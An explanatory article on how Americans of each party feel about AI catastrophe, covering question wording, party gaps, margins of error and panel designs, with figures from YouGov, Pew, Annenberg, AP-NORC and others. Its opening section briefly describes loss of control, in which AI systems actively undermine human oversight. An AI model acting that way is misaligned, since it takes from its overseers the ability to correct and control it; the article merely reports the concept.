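# Public Worry About AI Catastrophe: Differences Between American Parties and Between Countries

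## What the surveys measure and how to read a difference between groups

Opinion surveys now ask people whether artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, kill very many people or end humanity. Comparing answers between groups can help show whether this worry is becoming concentrated in one American party, and whether it is found mainly in Western, or even English-speaking, countries. A difference between groups can reflect what people think, but it can also come from the wording of a question, how the pollster found respondents, or chance.

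An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI kills very many people, ends humanity or permanently takes control from it. Experts mostly fear two routes to it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026): humans turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or humans lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This can happen actively, when the systems undermine oversight, or passively, when people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Some experts find these scenarios implausible, while others consider human extinction a real possibility. P(doom), insiders' shorthand for a personal estimate of the odds, has no fixed meaning, since some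 people count only literal extinction as doom and others include the collapse of civilization. A respondent who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity may have any of these scenarios in mind.

### Three kinds of question

A catastrophe question mentions extinction, a threat to human survival or loss of human control. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which together make up the headline figure of 73%.

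A general-feeling question asks whether AI makes people excited, nervous, hopeful or worried, without mentioning any catastrophe. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Someone who picks "more concerned" could be thinking of extinction, losing a job, or a chatbot that gets things wrong.

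A policy question is about what should be done, such as regulating, slowing or stopping AI development. For example, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans in the same September survey supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

One person can be excited about AI, fear extinction and want regulation without contradiction. Someone might give AI a 90% chance of curing diseases and making everyone richer, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. That person has good reason to be excited about the benefits, to fear the risk and to want rules that reduce it. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, a company that builds some of the most capable AI systems, has given a similar estimate, putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, as Axios notes.

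If the same people answered both of Quinnipiac's questions, at least 59% of them must have both expressed fear and supported rules, because the 73% and the 86% add up to 159%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a public that is optimistic about scientific advances, concerned about jobs, and inclined to slow AI development without stopping it. Using AI doesn't seem to eliminate worry either, since 48% of daily users say they are worried about it, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

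An answer to one kind of question therefore can't be used as an answer to another. Republican support for regulation would not show that Republicans fear extinction, and in a country where many people say AI makes them nervous, they may be nervous about unemployment.

Belief is also separate from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. The 25% in the title held this belief but left AI off their list. "Don't care" is a strong reading, because voters who can list only two issues may leave out others they care about. But the result does show that people can hold a frightening belief without it deciding their vote.

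### Party gaps, leaners and polarization

The party gap is the percentage of Democrats who give an answer minus the percentage of Republicans who give the same answer. If 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans say they are worried, the gap is +10 points. If the percentages are reversed, the gap is −10 points.

Polarization is a party gap that grows over time, so a single poll can show a gap but not polarization. In late 2024, Rutgers University found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%. Democrats had gone from 11 points above Republicans to 12 points below them, while overall confidence stayed at about 46%. Neither the national total nor the size of the gap would have shown that the parties had switched positions.

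Both parties can have majorities on the same side and still differ by 20 points. People also disagree about what to call a given split. When the polling firm YouGov asked Americans about a policy with 55% support in one group and 45% in another, 57% called the groups divided and 27% said the groups agreed. Headlines about "bipartisan concern" and "a partisan divide" can therefore be based on the same numbers, and the parties' percentages are more informative than either phrase.

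Pollsters differ in whom they count as a Republican or a Democrat. AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, includes "leaners", who are independents who say they lean toward a party, in that party's total. Its September 2026 poll (AP-NORC, 2026) had 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, with the other 405 people recorded as independents, others or non-answers. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks people whether they consider themselves "a Republican, a Democrat, an Independent, or what", and keeps those who choose "Independent" separate from the parties. If leaners hold milder versions of their party's views, including them will shrink the party gap, so two pollsters could report different gaps from the same public on the same day.

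### Who answers, and how often

A repeated cross-section asks a new sample of people the same question each time. It shows how overall worry and the gap between parties change, but not which people changed their views or their party. Suppose 50 of 100 Republicans are worried about AI, and then 10 of the worried ones stop calling themselves Republicans. The next poll will find that 40 of the remaining 90 Republicans are worried, or 44%. Worry among Republicans will appear to have dropped by 6 points, even though nobody changed their mind about AI.

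A panel survey interviews the same people more than once, so it can show whether individuals changed their view of AI, their party, or both. But people drop out, and those who stay may start to pay more attention to a subject because they keep answering questions about it.

Many pollsters draw their samples from a "panel", a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys, but don't follow the same individuals from poll to poll. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes such a design. NORC randomly draws members from its pool for each survey, so a series of these polls is a repeated cross-section, even though the documentation often uses the word "panel".

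Repeating a question is a reliable way to measure change only if the wording stays the same. When Pew first asked its general-feeling question in 2021, it gave a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", as Roser points out; later versions just say "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew treats the results as one trend, which is probably fair for a large shift and less safe for a small one. Changing the interview method can also affect results. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) warn that some of their trends compare online questionnaires with older telephone polls, and that differences may reflect the switch. People may admit things online that they would not tell an interviewer.

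A probability sample is drawn at random from the population. NORC starts from a list that covers about 97% of US households, picks households at random, and invites them by mail, email, telephone and in person to join a pool of survey takers. People still choose whether to take part. For AP-NORC's July 2026 poll, about 25% of the invited households had joined the pool and about 30% of the members drawn from it completed the survey, for an overall response rate of 7.4%. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some people more and others less, until the sample matches the population on age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting corrects many differences between the sample and the population, but it can miss those that none of these traits captures, such as a greater interest in technology among people who like surveys.

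Volunteer online panels, which anyone can sign up to, depend much more heavily on such adjustments. For *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026), YouGov interviewed 1,045 people online, matched them down to 1,000 on gender, age, race and education, and then weighted the result. Done carefully, this can produce good estimates, but random sampling theory no longer guarantees them. The consulting firm Narrative Strategies (2026) notes that a traditional margin of error "does not strictly apply" to its own volunteer sample. The errors can be large. Roser cites a volunteer poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. On Pew's probability-based panel, the figure was 3%.

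That example should make anyone cautious about small percentages for extreme-sounding beliefs, such as belief in human extinction by AI. Volunteers remain useful for experiments, because if chance decides which of two messages each one reads, a difference between the two groups' answers can't come from who signed up.

### How large a gap has to be

A random sample rarely matches the population exactly, because chance determines who is picked. The margin of sampling error shows how large the mismatch is likely to be. At the usual 95% level, if a pollster drew many samples the same way, each sample's result, plus or minus its margin, would give a range that contained the population's true figure about 95 times in 100.

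For its poll of September 24–28, 2026, AP-NORC reports a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points for all adults, 4.7 for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats. News stories quote the 2.9-point margin, but it is the wrong one for a party gap, because the gap is the difference between two estimates and each has its own sampling error.

Adding the two margins gives 9.0, which is too pessimistic, because it assumes that luck pushes both figures as far as it can in opposite directions. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, sets out the rule for independent samples: their variances add. A margin is a fixed multiple (1.96) of the square root of the variance, so the squares of the margins add as well:

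$$\text{margin on the gap} = \sqrt{4.7^2 + 4.3^2} = \sqrt{40.58} \approx 6.4 \text{ points}$$

In this poll, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The gap on whether AI is developing too fast was 22 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), which is too large to plausibly be chance.

Polarization is harder to establish, because a change in the gap involves four estimates, two from each poll. If both polls have the margins above, the margin on the change is

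$$\sqrt{6.4^2 + 6.4^2} \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

Smaller polls have larger margins of error. AP-NORC's July 2026 survey had margins of 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans, which gives a margin of about 8.1 points on the gap between the parties and about 10.3 on any change in that gap between July and September. So if a party gap rises from 10 points to 15 between two ordinary polls, nobody can tell from those polls alone whether the parties have moved apart. To detect a 5-point change, AP-NORC would need about 7,000 adults in each poll instead of 2,140. It is cheaper to look for a gap that keeps moving in the same direction over a long series of polls.

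The calculation assumes that the Democrats and Republicans in a poll are separate random samples, which is reasonable because nobody is in both groups, and that the two polls are separate draws. It uses the 95% level, so about one in 20 questions on which the parties truly agree should still show a "significant" gap. The published margins are for an answer that splits a group 50–50, which gives the largest margin, so the exact figure for the 22-point gap above is closer to 6.0 than to 6.4.

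Weighting increases sampling error, as Langer Research's *MoE Machine* explains, and the margins include this increase. A simple random sample of 669 Republicans would have a margin of about 3.8 points. AP-NORC's margin of 4.7 points means that its sample of 669 Republicans is about as precise as a simple random sample of 435 people.

A different formula applies when both percentages come from the same people, as when more Americans feel concerned than excited. Those answers compete, because anyone who picks one can't pick the other, and Franklin gives the margin for shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ respondents as

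$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{(p_1+p_2)-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n-1}}$$

These calculations don't account for badly worded questions, dishonest answers or people who never respond. Comparisons between countries also involve differences in translation, answering habits and who gets into the sample.

### Why agreement between groups matters

How widely a worry has spread is a clue to where it came from. If Americans feared AI only because one party's leaders or one television channel had told them a mistaken story, the fear should cluster among people who trust that source. If groups with different leaders and news sources share the worry, a single shared error is a less likely explanation. For example, if each source has a 30% chance of misleading its audience, two groups that rely on the same source will both be misled 30% of the time, compared with 9% for two groups whose sources err independently.

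In a survey that the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) published in July, 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. But Americans of different parties watch many of the same films, use the same chatbots and hear the same few researchers and company heads. Agreement between countries with different languages and governments would count for more, as long as the surveys there measured the same thing. Even then, it would be better evidence that the worry doesn't come from one party or one country than that the danger is real, since few respondents anywhere have studied what an AI system would need to be able to do to escape human control.

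## Repeated American surveys: how the party gap has moved since 2021

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals went from 3 points below conservatives to 17 points above them, so the two groups polarized on the specific question of extinction.

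But liberals aren't the same people as Democrats, and two dates are weak evidence of a trend. YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), conducted about 13 months apart, break down answers to the extinction question by party. Other organizations have also repeated AI questions. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* belongs to a series that began in 2021. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked mostly the same people the same questions twice in 2026 and published both sets of answers in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios and the Harris Poll rank the reputations of 100 well-known companies each year and compare Democrats' and Republicans' scores.

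In each row, the gap is positive if Democrats (or liberals) gave the answer more often.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, by ideology) | 2023: liberals 42%, conservatives 45% | September 2026: liberals 61%, conservatives 44% | −3 to +17 |
| Same question (YouGov, by party) | March 2025: Democrats 38%, Republicans 35% | March–April 2026: Democrats 52%, Republicans 48% | +3 to +4 |
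| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | March 2025: Democrats 41%, Republicans 39% | March–April 2026: Democrats 51%, Republicans 41% | +2 to +10 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 2021: Republicans higher | June 2025: level | Negative to about 0 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | February–March 2026: Democrats 45%, Republicans 38% | June–July 2026: Democrats 41%, Republicans 36% | +7 to +5 |
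| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | February–March 2026: Democrats 77%, Republicans 53% | June–July 2026: Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% | +24 to +22 |
| Oppose new data centers nearby (Annenberg) | February–March 2026: Democrats 57%, Republicans 39% | June–July 2026: Democrats 69%, Republicans 54% | +18 to +15 |
| OpenAI's reputation score (Axios Harris) | 2024: Republicans 1 point higher | 2026: Republicans 12 points higher | −1 to −12 |

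The comparisons that start in 2024 or earlier all show Democrats or liberals becoming more negative about AI relative to Republicans or conservatives. Those that cover a year or less mostly show little change in the gap. The parties may be moving apart slowly, or they may have moved apart when few pollsters were asking about AI.

### YouGov's question and its variants

YouGov asks how concerned people are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Its headline figure combines people who are very or somewhat concerned. The first wave appeared in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and YouGov repeated the question in November 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reported on a wave from the end of 2024, and YouGov (2025) published another from June 2025.

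| Dates | Sample | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 (variant) | 1,000 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Worry fell by 10 points from a high starting point in 2023, then recovered nearly all of it. The first wave came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. YouGov had also just asked the same respondents about that letter, quoting its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. The letter and these questions may have led respondents to report more worry.

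Critics said so on social media, and within days YouGov ran a second poll to meet their objections. YouGov explains that the new version dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the question about a pause later in the questionnaire. It opened by asking how likely the human race was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, whatever the cause. It then listed AI among nine possible causes and asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking how concerned people were. The 10% of respondents who called extinction by AI impossible skipped the question about concern. In the second poll, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% in the first, so the leading questions seem to have made very little difference.

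On the longer list, AI ranked fifth of nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and just ahead of an act of God (42%) and an asteroid impact (37%). Before YouGov named any causes, only 43% were concerned about human extinction, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI. This is illogical, since extinction by AI is one kind of human extinction. YouGov attributes it to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general event that includes it. The question itself therefore probably prompts some of the worry measured in this series.

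Another objection is that the wording is ambiguous. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that "how concerned are you" might or might not invite people to take probability into account. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction could still say "very concerned" because extinction would be so terrible. The second 2023 poll gives some idea of how much this matters, since it also measured likelihood. In that poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the two figures were nearly equal, at 44% and 46%. The same people may not have given both answers, but the similar figures make it less plausible that the concern comes mostly from people who consider the danger remote.

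Other wordings give very different levels. In August 2023, YouGov polled registered voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulating AI. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's news item, reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Those percentages are more than 30 points above the shares of liberals and conservatives who were "concerned" in the same year. People can believe that something could happen someday without being concerned about it. In both cases, though, the right was 3 points ahead of the left. A lead that small is well within sampling error for a poll of ordinary size, so these results are better evidence that the two sides started level than that Republicans were once more worried.

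In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 people about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, without mentioning AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. This 9-point gap is wider than the 4-point gap YouGov found a few weeks later when it asked about AI by name, but the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Democrats' greater concern may partly reflect unease about technology in general rather than AI in particular.

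One YouGov question shows a gap in the opposite direction, but it isn't good evidence that Republicans feared AI more. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose robots or AI. This 6-point difference is within sampling error. Democrats also had fewer picks left for AI, because 56% of them chose climate change and 35% chose a pandemic, compared with 12% and 19% of Republicans.

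### When the gap opened and who moved

Between March 2025 and spring 2026, concern about extinction rose by 14 points among Democrats and 13 points among Republicans. Both increases are larger than their margins of error, which are roughly 9 and 10 points. Independents stayed at 38%. The gap between Democrats and Republicans went from 3 points to 4, so there is little sign that Americans were sorting themselves by party on this question, even in a year of fast-rising worry, when sorting would have been likely to show.

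The parties moved closer together in one respect, the share of people who were "not at all concerned" about AI ending the human race. In March 2025, this was 29% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats. By the spring of 2026, it was 17% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats, so many Republicans seem to have stopped dismissing the idea. The headline figure doesn't show this difference between the parties because it combines people who dismiss the idea with those who are unsure or not very concerned.

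About five months later, liberals were 17 points more worried than conservatives. The gap may have opened over the summer of 2026, or it may have already existed in April without showing up in the party figures, because many Democrats aren't liberals. If half of Democrats called themselves liberal in April and 61% of those liberals were already worried, then 43% of the other Democrats would have had to be worried for the overall Democratic figure to be 52%. That is plausible, given that the figure for independents was 38%.

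The same explanation fits Republicans less well. If three-quarters of them were conservatives, of whom 44% were worried, then 60% of moderate and liberal Republicans must have been worried to bring the party's total to 48%, about the same share as among liberals in September. Sampling error could account for some of the discrepancy, so this calculation is only slight evidence of a recent change.

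By September 2026, the party gap on a related question was large. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a September 18–21 poll, though "risks" could include job losses and fake videos.

Between the endpoints, worry rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by 1 point among conservatives. But conservative worry probably changed in between. Only 35% of Republicans were worried in March 2025, 10 points below the 2023 figure for conservatives, and a year later 48% were. Most likely, both sides became less worried after 2023 and more worried again in 2025, with conservatives returning to about their earlier level and liberals rising far above theirs.

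### Whether chance or changing labels could explain the shift

YouGov's spring 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.8 points for the whole sample. After weighting, the margin is roughly 6.6 points for its 362 Democrats, 7.2 for its 309 Republicans and 10 for the gap between them. The 4-point Democratic lead could therefore have been anything from a Republican lead of 6 to a Democratic lead of 14. Single YouGov polls are too small to track the party gap closely, and its apparent stability between 2025 and 2026 may be partly due to chance.

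The shift between liberals and conservatives is probably too large to be sampling error. If the September 2026 poll had YouGov's usual sample of about 1,100 people, including 300 liberals and 350 conservatives, the 17-point gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The margin on the 20-point change since 2023 would be 10 to 14 points, depending on which 2023 survey supplied the starting figures, as their samples ranged from 1,000 to 20,810 people. The change would fall within sampling error only if each of the four groups, liberals and conservatives in both years, had about 160 people or fewer.

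Although editors pick striking numbers for headlines, and such numbers are more likely to be flukes, chance alone would produce a change this large only about once in 150 comparisons, even on the least favorable of these assumptions. With the largest 2023 sample, the figure would be closer to once in 8,000. The true uncertainty is greater than the formula implies because YouGov's respondents are volunteers. But a steady bias in who volunteers would affect both years and mostly cancel out of the change.

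The rise among liberals could also have come from people changing their political label rather than their view of AI. Of every 100 liberals in 2023, 42 were worried about extinction. For relabeling alone to raise that share to 61%, 31 of the 58 unworried liberals would have had to stop calling themselves liberal while every worried one kept the label, or 19 unworried liberals would have had to leave and 19 worried newcomers replace them. Few people can have chosen their ideology by their view of human extinction, so relabeling can't plausibly account for 19 points. It may have contributed a point or two, for instance if unworried technology enthusiasts drifted to the right.

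YouGov's weighting gives a sense of how much changes in party membership could affect the gap. In the April 2023 variant, YouGov set Democrats at 33% of the public and Republicans at 28%, based on the party people had named before March 2022. Its 2026 poll used the party people had named around the 2024 election, with Democrats at 31% and Republicans at 33%. The Republican group had grown by about 5 percentage points of the population. If 45% of the original group were worried, the Republican figure would drop to 38% if no newcomers were worried and rise to 53% if all of them were. Newcomers who resembled the country as a whole would barely change it. The 5-point gain is a net figure, and the number of people who switched in either direction was surely higher, but only a very lopsided exchange would create a big gap.

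Age can't explain why liberals are more worried than conservatives, because it no longer predicts worry. In the 2023 variant, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Young Americans lean left, so age could have helped explain the ideological gap then. By spring 2026, however, 43% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest were concerned. The change also shows that a divide between groups of Americans can close within three years.

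### General feelings about AI

In Pew's surveys starting in 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By the time Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 people on June 9–15, 2025, the parties were level. This sample is more than four times as large as YouGov's usual one, so the estimate is fairly precise. Three months earlier, YouGov had also found Democrats and Republicans about equally worried about extinction. In both series, a small or moderate Republican lead in concern had disappeared by mid-2025.

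Although the two questions agree, they don't necessarily measure the same thing. YouGov also lets people choose words that describe how they feel about advances in AI. The share choosing "concerned" was 47% in both March 2025 and spring 2026, with Democrats going from 53% to 54% and Republicans from 44% to 45%. Over the same period, worry about extinction rose by 8 points nationally and by much more in each party, a change that the "concerned" figures don't show. The share choosing "scared" followed the rise more closely, increasing by 7 points among both Democrats (to 31%) and Republicans (to 24%), though it fell among independents.

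Of the general measures in YouGov's party tables, only expectations about AI's effects on society show signs of a growing party gap. The share of Democrats who thought these effects would be negative rose from 41% to 51%, while the Republican share went from 39% to 41%. The Democratic rise only just exceeds its margin of error, and the 8-point increase in the gap is well short of its margin of about 14 points. This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the Rutgers finding that Democrats went from having more confidence in AI than Republicans to having less.

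### Ratings of AI companies

In 2024, Republicans scored the reputation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, 1 point higher than Democrats did. By 2026, the gap between the parties was 12 points. Axios also notes widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

The ratings seem to follow each company's political position at least as much as what its products might do, so it would be a mistake to treat the party gap as a gap in fear. Anthropic builds some of the most powerful models in the world, and if Democrats were marking down companies for putting humanity at risk, it should have suffered along with OpenAI. Yet its party gap was 1 point, and it ranked 15th in the country, compared with 68th for OpenAI. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration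 by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. It also suggests that job worries may play a part, since young people lean Democratic and are worried about losing entry-level jobs.

### The same people, interviewed twice

Unlike these surveys, Annenberg's panel can show whether individual Americans changed their minds, because it interviewed many of the same people twice. The center interviewed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. It sorted them by the party they had named in an earlier survey, leaners included, so party switching between the two waves can't have moved the results. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, but its panel can show how quickly people change their opinions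 about AI in general and whether they do so along party lines.

Opposition to building new data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI systems run on, also changed within four months. Among the people Annenberg interviewed twice, opposition to building them nearby rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). Comparing the two full samples gives a similar rise of 11.8 points but a wider interval, 6.9 to 16.6, which shows how following the same people can make an estimate more precise. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Many people in both parties had therefore turned against something related to AI, but the parties had not moved apart.

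Expectations of AI's impact on the country seem to have changed much less. Among those interviewed twice, the share expecting a negative impact over the next 10 years changed by −1.4 points, with an interval from −5.1 to +2.3, so there may have been no overall change. But many people changed their individual answers. The correlation between a person's spring and summer answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The spring answers therefore account for about 41% of the variation in the summer ones. Some of the remaining variation is real change, and some comes from people choosing "somewhat negative" one day and "very negative" another without changing their minds. Attitudes this unstable could still shift substantially if something pushed them in one direction.

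Annenberg found a wide party gap on regulation that barely moved. Majorities of both parties said in both waves that the government had done too little. The share who thought it had done about the right amount fell from 38% to 31% among Republicans and from 13% to 12% among Democrats. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% said in the spring that the government had done too little, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

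The figures for independents are less reliable. In the spring press release, 72% of them said "too little", but in the full results published in August, the figure for the same wave is 61%. The group has only about 160 people, and the August version also includes people who gave no party, which may explain the difference.

The parties differed less on who should regulate AI. In the spring, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead, while 15% of each party preferred the states. Most of the others weren't sure.

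The party gap also depended heavily on what AI might affect. In the summer wave, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 16 points for jobs and 9 for personal privacy. In the spring, Annenberg found that 57% of each party expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research. The parties were divided over the environment long before AI became a subject of debate, so some of what looks like a partisan view of AI may reflect that older disagreement.

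Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In each party, 22% said Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, while only 6% or 7% said so about immigration. Annenberg interprets this as a sign that AI has not yet become a party issue. That seems right compared with immigration, but the 65-point gap is also about three times the gap Annenberg found on whether the government was doing too little. The main difference between those two questions is that this one named two politicians.

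## American polls of 2026, compared question by question

Six national polls asked Americans about AI in September 2026, and the gap between the parties ranged from zero to 68 points. All six were taken within about three weeks, so changing opinion can explain little of that range, and most of it comes from differences in the questions.

Events that month may have raised the level of worry. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that a researcher had just quit Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Amodei had also called on the top American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, backed the idea, while Trump dismissed warnings about human extinction. General opinion of AI seems to have been steadier. In September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives,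 a share that Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed since March.

### Human survival and loss of control

In that Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 14% were "not so concerned" and 11% were not concerned at all. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But in the May 29 to June 3 poll that Jain discussed for the magazine The Argument, only 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

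These figures are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 10% could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, because Quinnipiac asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The same person would tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely. Such people could account for the whole 46-point difference, though the polls also differ in their dates and samples.

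Many of the 73% may also have been thinking of malicious people using AI. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it.

The most useful September evidence on party differences over extinction is an online Public First poll of 2,064 adults, conducted for Politico on September 13–15. It asked how large the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. That share was 70% among people who voted for Harris in 2024 and 60% among those who voted for Trump.

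If each group made up a third of the sample and weighting raised the margins of error by a fifth, the margin of error on this 10-point gap would be about 6 points. The gap is therefore probably real, but most people on both sides saw a substantial risk. Sorting people by vote rather than by party leaves out nonvoters and puts independents with the candidate they chose, much as grouping leaners with a party does.

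According to Landymore, Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain, so the gap between them came from people who called the risk moderate or significant. But online polls can overstate extreme beliefs, and an answer that few people sincerely give can't produce a gap of many points. If only 5 of the 17 percentage points for "almost certain" were sincere, a split of 6% to 4% between the two groups of voters would be large in proportion but would still look like a tie.

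Quinnipiac's national figure also somewhat limits how partisan the worry can be. If Republicans are 30% of adults and only half of them are concerned about human survival, about 83% of everyone else would have to be concerned to produce the national figure of 73%. That is possible, but Politico's figure for Trump voters makes it more likely that a majority of Republicans shared the concern.

One poll found slightly more worry about loss of control among Republicans than among Democrats. In June 2026, Narrative Strategies gave 1,033 registered voters a list of worries about AI, and they picked about three each. Half of Republicans chose "Humans losing control of powerful AI systems", compared with 44% of Democrats and 40% of independents. It ranked second among Republicans, behind misinformation and scams, and fifth among Democrats, who also chose privacy, jobs and children's safety more often.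 It was the only specific worry on the list that Republicans chose more often than Democrats.

The 6-point Republican lead is within sampling error, so it doesn't establish that Republicans fear loss of control more than Democrats do. But it makes a large Democratic lead on this question unlikely, at least in June. The figure for independents comes from only 118 people and has a margin of error of about 9 points.

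AP-NORC's September poll came closer to asking about policy. About 8 in 10 adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that most Democrats and most Republicans held this view. Some of these people surely fear an AI takeover, but others may just want a human to check AI's work. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about reading medical scans, where extinction isn't at stake, and 81% preferred a combination of AI and a human, even if the AI were proven more accurate.

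### General worry and the effect of the cut-point

Two surveys seem to conflict on whether the parties differ in their general worry about AI. In YouGov's September 18–21 poll for The Economist, the parties were 24 points apart on whether AI's risks are very serious (53% to 29%, with independents at 45%). In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, they were 1 point apart on whether AI is at least somewhat risky for society (85.2% to 84.2%).

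The cut-point is the place on an answer scale where a pollster separates "concerned" from "not concerned", and moving it can create or remove a gap between the parties. If 32% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans in YouGov's poll had chosen a milder answer such as "somewhat serious", adding them to those who chose "very serious" would give 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans, almost exactly the Wisconsin result.

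The rest of the Wisconsin figures don't support this as an explanation for the disagreement between the two surveys. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports the Wisconsin answers on a five-point scale. With a stricter cut-point that counts only the top two answers, the parties still agreed, at 48.7% of Democrats, 49.5% of independents and 47.0% of Republicans.

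Readers can also compare cut-points within a single question in two other polls. Narrative Strategies asked about AI making decisions about people without enough human judgment or a clear way to challenge mistakes, and Politico asked about the destruction of humanity.

| Question | Lower cut-point | Higher cut-point |
|---|---|---|
| AI's risk to society (Eom and colleagues) | At least somewhat risky: Democrats 85.2%, Republicans 84.2% | Top two answers: Democrats 48.7%, Republicans 47.0% |
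| AI decisions without enough human judgment (Narrative Strategies) | At least somewhat concerned: Democrats 82%, Republicans 79% | Very concerned: Democrats 43%, Republicans 41% |
| Risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, in The Express Tribune) | At least moderate: Harris voters 70%, Trump voters 60% | Almost certain: about equal |

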